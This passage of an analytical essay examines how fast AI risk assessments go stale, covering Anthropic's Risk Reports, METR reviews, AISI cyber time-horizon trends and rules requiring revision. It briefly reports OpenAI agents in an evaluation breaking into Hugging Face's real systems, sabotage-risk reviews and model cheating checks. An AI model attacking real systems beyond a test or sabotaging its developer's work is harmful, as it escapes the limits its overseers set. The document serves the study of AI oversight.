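Excess movement can be much larger outside tournaments. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make*, used a national survey to study people's earnings expectations and found that they moved about five times as much as the fall in uncertainty justified. The paper's simulations suggest that survey error alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

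Overreacting to weak evidence may be the main danger for an office that updates its forecasts weekly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. In most weeks the office will have only weak evidence. If its staff feel that each update must contain something new, they will probably move the forecast too much in quiet weeks, and perhaps too little when an important result arrives.

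### How quickly medical reviews go out of date

Medical researchers have measured how long written conclusions last. In a *systematic review*, researchers use a method they set in advance to gather all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Many reviews combine the results into one estimate. Like an intelligence estimate, a review has a coverage date.

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, looking for the first new evidence important enough to justify updating each one. They counted a review as out of date if new trials changed the statistical significance of its main result or changed the size of the effect by at least half. They also counted new findings about harm and other differences that would matter to a doctor's decision. Their *Definitions and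 Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007) sets out these rules in detail.

Half the reviews lasted at least 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years, and for 7% the new evidence already existed on the day of publication. Because the reviews aged at such different rates, a fixed schedule would suit few of them. Checking every review after five years would leave many outdated ones in use, and most of the work of rewriting every review after one year would be unnecessary.

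These figures do not apply to AI, where the systems under study change much faster than drugs do, but an institute could easily use the same method. It would list its past conclusions, define in advance what would overturn each one, and record when that happened. The results would show which kinds of judgment need frequent checks.

In a *living systematic review*, reviewers search for new studies on a fixed schedule, often every month, and add important evidence soon after it appears. Because this takes a lot of work, they usually do it only when the answer matters to a current decision, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new studies that could change the answer are likely.

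The team searches every month but needs to do a full revision only when a new study could change the conclusion or how confident readers should be in it. If a search finds nothing, the team changes only the date of the last search, so readers know that somebody has looked. If it finds a small study that would not affect the conclusion, the team can record the study and wait to revise. The team returns to ordinary updating when the answer is settled or no longer matters to a decision.

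The main burden of a living review is staff time. People have to search for studies, assess them and edit the review for as long as it continues, whereas work on an ordinary review ends at publication. Journals also have to find reviewers for each new version, and readers have to know which version they are using.

Frequent updating can also introduce errors. Trials with favourable results tend to be published sooner than disappointing ones, so a review updated as soon as new results come out may be too optimistic. AI evaluations can have a similar problem when a developer publishes good scores at launch and independent tests follow weeks later.

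Testing data repeatedly as they accumulate also raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose a treatment has no effect and researchers use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A single test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If they test the growing data at ten equally spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 19%. A stricter threshold for each test can prevent this increase, but researchers then need stronger evidence before they report an effect.

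### AI forecasters and the cost of re-estimation

The CIA's method needed hundreds of human ratings for each update, and living reviews need permanent staff. AI systems could update estimates frequently with much less human work if they forecast well enough, and results from 2026 suggest that they do on some kinds of questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) explains that professional forecasters answer some of the same questions to provide a benchmark. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professionals answered 99 of them.

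Bots and people compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses, reports that one bot placed 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup and another placed 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup. But most entrants skipped many of the questions. Among the 54 forecasters who answered most of them in spring 2026, the second bot also placed 33rd, in the lower half.

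The best AI models now probably match superforecasters on a separate benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

An office could now have bots update probability estimates for hundreds of questions every day, with analysts examining only the large changes. That would remove much of the labour that made the CIA's method impractical. The office would still have to write questions with clear answers, and much of what matters in a risk judgment is hard to express that way. Bots that rely on public sources would also miss unpublished test results. If several bots use the same model, they may make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

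The results from 2026 suggest that AI systems can forecast well, but they do not show that forecasting more often makes them better. Bots make this easy to test. Researchers could give identical copies of one bot the same forecasting questions, let some copies revise daily and others monthly, and compare their accuracy and excess movement. The copies would not differ in skill or diligence, so any consistent difference in results would come from how often they revised.

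## How old AI risk reports are when they appear

Medical researchers could measure how long their reviews stayed current because each review had a coverage date and a conclusion that new trials could overturn. AI risk reports rarely state their conclusions so plainly, but many include dates, so readers can calculate how old the evidence was at publication. It is harder to tell whether that age mattered, because experts disagree even when they have all had the same evidence from the start.

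### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm could result, and how to reduce that harm. About a hundred experts write it, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and some thirty governments nominate advisers. The first edition came out on 29 January 2025 and covered research up to 5 December 2024, 55 days earlier.

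During those 55 days, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which scored far higher than earlier models on hard problems in programming and abstract reasoning. The chapters were finished, so Bengio added a note. He asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts stopped writing, and said that nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world. The note was honest and took little effort, but it did not go through the report's conclusions one by one, so readers had to guess which ones the new results had weakened.

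The report's evidence aged more during the wait for the next document than during the report lag. Bengio's group published its first update on 15 October 2025, so anyone who consulted the report the day before was relying on evidence at least 313 days old. In general, the evidence in a series is oldest just before the next issue appears, when its age equals the report lag plus the wait between issues. Cutting the lag from 55 days to 25 would have reduced those 313 days by less than a tenth.

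The October update covered capabilities and what they meant for risk. By then several developers had added safeguards to their newest models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed 41 days later, and the second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. Like the memoranda that US agencies sent to holders of an estimate, each update covered part of the subject. Experts can agree on a partial update faster than on a new edition, but readers then have to work out which parts of the previous edition are still current.

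### Anthropic's February report and the review in May

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and published the first of its Risk Reports, which describe what its models can do, what safeguards it has, and how much risk remains.

One danger it covered was automated research and development. If models could do the work of a large team of researchers, AI or weapons might improve faster than anyone could prepare for. Anthropic argued that the risk of this kind of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, was very low.

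METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced models, published a review of this argument in May. It accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only that evidence. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that Anthropic's tests were saturated, so its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. That possibility became the main issue in the autumn.

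METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had come out since Opus 4.6. It had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. The tests are better evidence than the lack of reports, which is only mildly reassuring because a company that had automated much of its own research might not announce it.

The delay therefore helped METR judge Opus 4.6, but it also made the judgment less useful. In April Anthropic had begun giving selected organisations a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's conclusion covered "Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", so in May it was still true but did not apply to the most capable Claude model then in use. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic later used the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as its example of a big jump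 in capability.

METR's wording was careful, but a hurried reader could still have thought "very low" described Anthropic in May 2026, when it described the models the company had in February.

Anthropic had tried another way of handling later models the year before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that the company judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and argued that its judgment also held for future models within a stated scope. With such a rule, a company can extend a judgment to a slightly better model without writing a new report. But someone has to check that each new model falls within the scope, which may be as difficult as the original assessment.

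External reviews can also be faster. A separate Anthropic report, dated 11 February 2026, assessed the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed it 29 days later, on 12 March. Anthropic had already revised the report by then and had sent METR the new version on 3 March, so METR published a review of each version.

### The August report and a factor of two

Anthropic's 186-page second Risk Report is dated 14 August 2026 and has a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the section on automated research, Anthropic had to decide whether AI had sped up its progress enough to cross a threshold in its own policy.

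Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the threshold in two ways. The company crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses it if progress accelerates dramatically, which requires both of these:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.
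2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power they use and also make their methods three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in scale. At double the rate, one year would bring about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

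This wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. Anthropic had decided that it would not count if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It had already clarified the definition once, in April. The February and August reports therefore used different definitions of automated research, and anyone comparing their conclusions has to allow for that.

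In its published August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was worded less confidently. In that version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

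Anthropic kept to this position in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, which states that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI.

In November the position changed within a few days:

- In an amended share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 5 November METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which they described as an early warning.
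- On 9 November Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain.
- On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again and said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows this because it counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress Anthropic observes. Anthropic can cross the threshold by changing its forecast, without any new measurement. An outsider who watches only test scores would not see this happen.

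The date of crossing matters in practice. Once Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, it must obtain a full external review of any Risk Report that covers the model and omits important information. It also takes on commitments that depend on how far it is ahead of its competitors. If the models did cross the threshold by mid-July, the public waited about 113 days for METR to raise the possibility and about 118 days for Anthropic to declare that the threshold had been met.

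### METR's study of research acceleration

METR could judge the July evidence in November partly because its staff had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people and included fifteen interviews. METR also examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

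They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main measurement used a score combining the results of many tests, which rose after October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When the staff varied other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, they got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. The staff thought this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

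METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and they do not measure how fast the company's models improve. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for it to run.

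METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, a week after METR's access ended, which is the shortest lag of all the documents discussed here. But outsiders cannot fully check it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR told readers where a redaction mattered but could not tell them what Anthropic had removed.

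Public releases would have given a less current picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that unreleased models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees were among METR's most useful data, because some models never reach the public. The August Risk Report describes one of these, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released, scored 50.3%.

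### The lags compared

The table gives a lag in days only where both dates are exact. For reviews, the lag runs from the date of the evidence or text under review.

| Document | Evidence up to | Published | Lag | What had changed by publication, or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 55 days | OpenAI had announced o3's results |
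| Update on capabilities | – | 15 October 2025 | – | The first edition's evidence was 314 days old |
| Update on safeguards | – | 25 November 2025 | – | The update on capabilities was 41 days old |
| Second edition | Late 2025 | 3 February 2026 | About two months | Anthropic published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 a week later |
| Anthropic, first Risk Report | February 2026 | February 2026 | – | Mythos Preview came out in April |
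| METR, review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days | Anthropic had revised the report |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* | 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64 days | Selected organisations had Mythos Preview |
| METR, review of the first Risk Report | February 2026 | May 2026 | About three months | The same |
| Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), August | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 30 days | Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date |
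| METR, review of its section on misalignment | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 days | Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
| METR, review of its section on automated research | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days | METR had finished its own study |
| METR, study of research acceleration | 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 7 days | Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its threshold |

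These documents can't give a typical lag for the field because there are too few of them and too many concern Anthropic, which probably appears so often because it publishes more than its competitors. The table does show that an outside review can be much more out of date when it appears than the report it reviews was. Anthropic's August report was 30 days old on publication, and the reviews added another 67 and 83 days.

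The two reviews of the August report also drew on different evidence, a difference that the lags do not reflect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. It came out on 20 October, but its evidence still dated from July. METR's review of 5 November used extensive further data from inside the company. Readers therefore need to know what new evidence the reviewers had, as well as when the review was published.

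Short updates can also rely on old evidence. METR published brief assessments of two models between the big reports. On 9 June METR (2026) reported testing Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tests could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought, partly because of background information on earlier models, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. On 1 September METR (2026) described a similar check of Mythos 5.1, based on scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview, a questionnaire and a few of METR's own tests. For background on trends, METR cited the Frontier Risk Report, whose assessment window had closed 169 days earlier.

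An update can reasonably rely on an earlier assessment, since nobody could redo a large one for every model, but the update's recent date can make the older judgment look recent too. For example, in the Opus 5.5 system card of 22 September, Anthropic repeated its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". Anthropic had run new tests on Opus 5.5, but the argument behind the rating covered evidence only up to July. Readers can detect this only if the update gives the date when the evidence behind each carried-over judgment ends.

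### Age and disagreement

Some of the disagreement in November had nothing to do with the report's age, so progress since Anthropic's July assessment cannot fully explain it. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

That argument used only evidence that Anthropic already had, so Anthropic and METR would still have disagreed about how to describe the result if METR had published its review on the same day as the report. The number itself could not resolve the disagreement either, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty METR found when it measured acceleration in October.

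Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, went further than its review. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the public version of the study with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. But Cotra was judging the situation in early November, so this conclusion is little evidence of who was right in July.

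Age played some part. By November METR had seen three more months of data, including scores for newer unreleased models. The new data made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump, and may have made METR more willing to believe that the change had begun by July. Anthropic based its own declaration on its expectations for the future, which may well have risen since the summer. No public document shows what the company expected in July, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its change of mind came from new evidence.

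Much of the confusion came from reducing an uncertain estimate to yes or no. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could describe an acceleration of 1.2 or one of 1.97. At 1.2, a reader could probably have relied on the statement for some months, but at 1.97 it might have been false within weeks or already false. If Anthropic had published the estimate with its range, readers in August would have known how close it was to the threshold.

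In the August report, Anthropic also downgraded its February judgment on biological weapons, which had been wrong from the start. It had since discovered that, over eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons filters. More frequent reports would have helped only if preparing them had led somebody to check the filters.

The misalignment rating, which went from "very low" to "low", is harder to classify. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists it among the ratings that became more severe. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument still supported "very low", and the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. A reader who sees only the labels cannot tell whether Anthropic found a new danger or lost confidence in its methods.

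### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

Governments also publish judgments that look several years ahead. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed how AI would affect the cyber threat over the next two years and judged that the more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. It published its next assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, more than fifteen months later, on 7 May 2025. The NCSC expected AI to make parts of a cyber attack faster and more effective, but judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part.

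"Unlikely" has a more definite meaning here than "serious possibility" had for Sherman Kent's colleagues, because British government analysts use a published scale on which it means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%. At that probability, one such attack in 2026 would not prove that the NCSC was wrong in May 2025, but nobody should use the figure after such an attack.

Results from 2026 have made the judgment harder to defend. In AISI's tests that spring, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

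It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack is what the NCSC meant. The NCSC was mainly assessing what criminals and hostile states would do, and neither directed this attack. The assessment also did not define "advanced" precisely enough to settle the question. But the NCSC's reason, that skilled people would have to remain involved, is much weaker now that hundreds of agents have broken into a real company without anyone directing them.

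Grabo's advice to judge capability and intention separately would help here, because the NCSC's 2025 wording covers both with a single probability. The NCSC could instead state in one sentence what AI systems have done without human direction, and when, and in another whether criminals or states are known to have done the same. Events in 2026 would have made the first sentence out of date but left the second question open, so the NCSC could have revised only the first.

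### Rules that require a revision

The JIC's judgment on the Falklands went out of date because nobody had a duty to re-examine it. AI developers now have some duties to re-examine their risk judgments, set by their own policies and by governments. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

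A rule can require action on a fixed date, when a model becomes more capable, or after some other event, such as a release or an accident.

| Source of the rule | Calendar | Capability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A Risk Report every three to six months | A separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | An external review if the trust that oversees the company asks for one |
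| EU code of practice | An updated report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models, with exceptions; a yearly review of its safety framework | Lighter tests at points the developer sets in advance, such as amounts of training compute; a new report if capabilities change materially | A new report if an incident or new research undermines the old one |
| California's SB 53 | A yearly review of the framework; a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | – | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; notice of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
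| New York's RAISE Act | A yearly review of the framework | – | Notice of a safety incident within 72 hours |

Calendar rules limit how old a judgment can get. Under Anthropic's policy, a report may be 30 days old when it is published, and the next may follow six months later, so the evidence in the first report can be about seven months old before readers get a replacement. If METR's central estimate is right, AI now progresses as much in seven months as it did in fourteen before October 2025.

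Anthropic chose these intervals knowing that shorter ones have drawbacks. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company extended this to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. US intelligence officials described the same conflict between daily reports and research. Anthropic gave a similar reason in July 2026 for allowing a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, since staff would no longer have to add very recent changes at short notice. Its policy page still listed the July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

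Commenting on the August report, Mowshowitz thought a one-month gap was now long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. That gap is only a small part of the seven months, so publishing reports more often would do more to limit the age of the evidence than shortening the gap. But given Anthropic's experience with three-month evaluations, more frequent reports might also be worse.

Capability rules can respond sooner, but most of them let the developer decide when they apply. Anthropic's 30-day limit for internal models runs from the day the company decides that a model poses significantly greater risks, not from the day employees start using it. The company could take two months to decide and still meet the deadline. The disagreement over 1.97 shows how long people can reasonably argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

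The EU code sets the most general condition, requiring developers to update their report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples include a model that gains new tools or more computing power while it runs, and new methods that show earlier tests were inaccurate. This condition covers cases that a fixed list would miss, but a developer and a regulator may disagree about what counts as reasonable grounds.

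Incident rules have the shortest deadlines, and outsiders can check compliance more easily because an accident has a date. SB 53 requires a developer to notify the state of a serious accident within 15 days, but not to revise its published risk assessment. Under the EU code, however, a serious incident can be a reason to update the report.

These rules apply to developers, not reviewers, so none of them would have made METR's May review cover Mythos Preview. Under Anthropic's policy, the company will ask external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. But the policy requires this process only in certain cases, and METR's reviews of the August report took more than 60 days.

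California's summaries come closest to addressing the delay over the August threshold. On the default schedule, a developer would have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a new summary of the risks from its internal models every three months, even if it had released nothing. The developer does not have to publish the summary, so state officials could learn of a changed judgment months before outside researchers or other governments.

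All four sets of rules apply to companies. None requires a government body such as the NCSC to reopen its own forecast when a model does something judged unlikely in that forecast.

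## Indicators of AI capability and the warning time they give

A rule that reopens a risk judgment when models become more capable needs some measure of capability. One of the most widely used is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If time horizons keep growing at a known pace, officials can estimate when models will reach a dangerous level and whether they have time to prepare. Within three months, AISI roughly halved its estimate of how long time horizons take to double. In a plausible example, a revision of that size eliminates nearly all the warning time.

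### How testers measure a time horizon

METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using mostly software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
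2. The model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools.
3. Staff check whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens, and rescore runs where necessary.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, so b was about 0.86. With that b, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour and a 20% chance on a 25-hour task.

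These percentages are averages over different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting a model retry a task would therefore help a criminal less than the 50% figure suggests.

The choice of success rate affects when a danger seems close. A fivefold difference between the horizons at 50% and 80% success is 2.3 doublings, so if horizons double every 4.7 months, models reach an eight-hour horizon at 50% about 11 months earlier than at 80%. The 50% rate suits a danger where failed attempts do the attacker little harm, but 80% is more suitable if a single failure would expose the attacker.

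A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### AISI's cyber series

AISI applies the method to tasks in which a model must find and exploit security weaknesses, for example by attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at 80% success and lets a model use at most 2.5 million tokens per task. With that limit, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

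In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. The February estimate was internal until AISI described it in a public post in May. By then AISI also had results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both well above either trend, but it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

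The newer models' time horizons are hard to estimate because the test has so few difficult tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few records of how long people took to complete them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of them. AISI can tell that both models have long time horizons, but it has no tasks hard enough to find where they start to fail.

The February estimate is more stable than these problems might suggest. When AISI left out any one of the earlier models, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks and got 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. The two sets of tasks need related skills, so the two estimates could share some errors, but different teams wrote and timed the tasks.

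AISI's later results come from a harder kind of test, the *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers AISI's most difficult range. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier ranges, and its builders did not build in a route for attackers. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models succeeded every time a run finished, but GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes. The result confirms that progress has continued since the spring, but it does not give a doubling time because each model either always or never solved the range.

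### Turning a trend into warning time

If a time horizon grows steadily, a simple formula gives the warning time that remains once people have prepared:

W = T × log2(threshold ÷ current level) − report lag − response time

T is the doubling time, and the logarithm is the number of doublings left before models reach the threshold. Suppose that models now have a one-hour horizon and officials think eight hours would be dangerous, so three doublings remain. Suppose also that the report takes four months to appear, about as long as METR took to review one section of Anthropic's August report, and that companies need nine months to strengthen their defences.

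| Doubling time | Basis | Months until eight hours | W in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 months | AISI, November 2025 | 24.0 | 11.0 |
| 5.0 months | AISI, February 2026, one model left out (slowest result) | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 14.1 | 1.1 |
| 4.2 months | METR's software tasks, as AISI calculated it | 12.6 | −0.4 |
| 4.1 months | AISI, February 2026, one model left out (fastest result) | 12.3 | −0.7 |

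A negative W means that models reach the threshold before the defences are ready. In this example, W is negative whenever the doubling time is below 4.3 months, a value within the range AISI got by leaving out single models. The data AISI had in February were therefore not enough to determine whether officials had any time to spare.

Cutting the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 shortens the time until the danger by about 40%, but it shortens W by 90%, because the report and the preparations take as long as before. Publishing the report after one month instead of four would add three months to W at any doubling time. This would matter little at the old pace but a great deal at the new one, because W is so much shorter.

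The formula assumes steady growth, but AISI describes its own curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. If a developer released a model with a four-hour horizon the day after the report's coverage date, two of the three doublings would have happened at once. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would reach eight hours 4.7 months later, and W would fall from 1 month to about −8. More generally, a sudden rise in the horizon by a factor of J removes T × log2(J) months of warning, which faster reporting afterwards cannot recover.

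Jumps of roughly this size do seem to happen. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Cotra had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. A few weeks after the forecast, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder. Cotra knew the data well and had already allowed for faster growth, but by 5 March, 50 days after making the forecast, thought it much too conservative.

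Mistakes about the current level can matter more than mistakes about the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example above, a 10% error in the doubling time changes W by 1.4 months, while a factor of 2.3 in the level changes it by 5.6 months.

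The error in the level cancels out if the threshold comes from the same set of timed tasks, because both numbers are then wrong by the same factor. The error remains if officials take the threshold from elsewhere, such as an expert's opinion of how long a real attack would take. Recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks could also distort the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this.

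### Alarms set below the danger

Testers cannot measure every model every day, so their tests must give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind planned for this in its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks first published in May 2024. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company sets the pass mark for its early-warning tests below these levels, so a pass should warn it that a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In the first version, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every three months of fine-tuning and after each sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

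The right gap between the alarm and the danger follows from the formula for W. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The alarm level must leave enough doublings to cover both that wait and the response:

alarm level = danger level ÷ 2^((testing interval + response time) ÷ T)

For a danger level of eight hours and a response time of nine months, ignoring the time testers need to produce a result, the formula gives these alarm levels:

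| Time between tests | T = 8 months | T = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 h 22 min | 1 h 50 min |
| 3 months | 2 h 50 min | 1 h 22 min |
| 6 months | 2 h 11 min | 53 min |

Testers have to recalculate the alarm level whenever the trend changes, because a level that was low enough at the old pace is too high at the faster one. Response time affects the level more than the testing interval does. If companies could respond in three months, testing every three months would allow an alarm at 3 hours 18 minutes even at the faster pace of progress. That is higher than monthly testing would allow with a nine-month response.

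Developers who schedule tests by compute, as Google DeepMind did, test more often when development speeds up. Responding to an alarm still takes the same number of months, so the gap in compute between the alarm and the danger has to grow with the speed of development.

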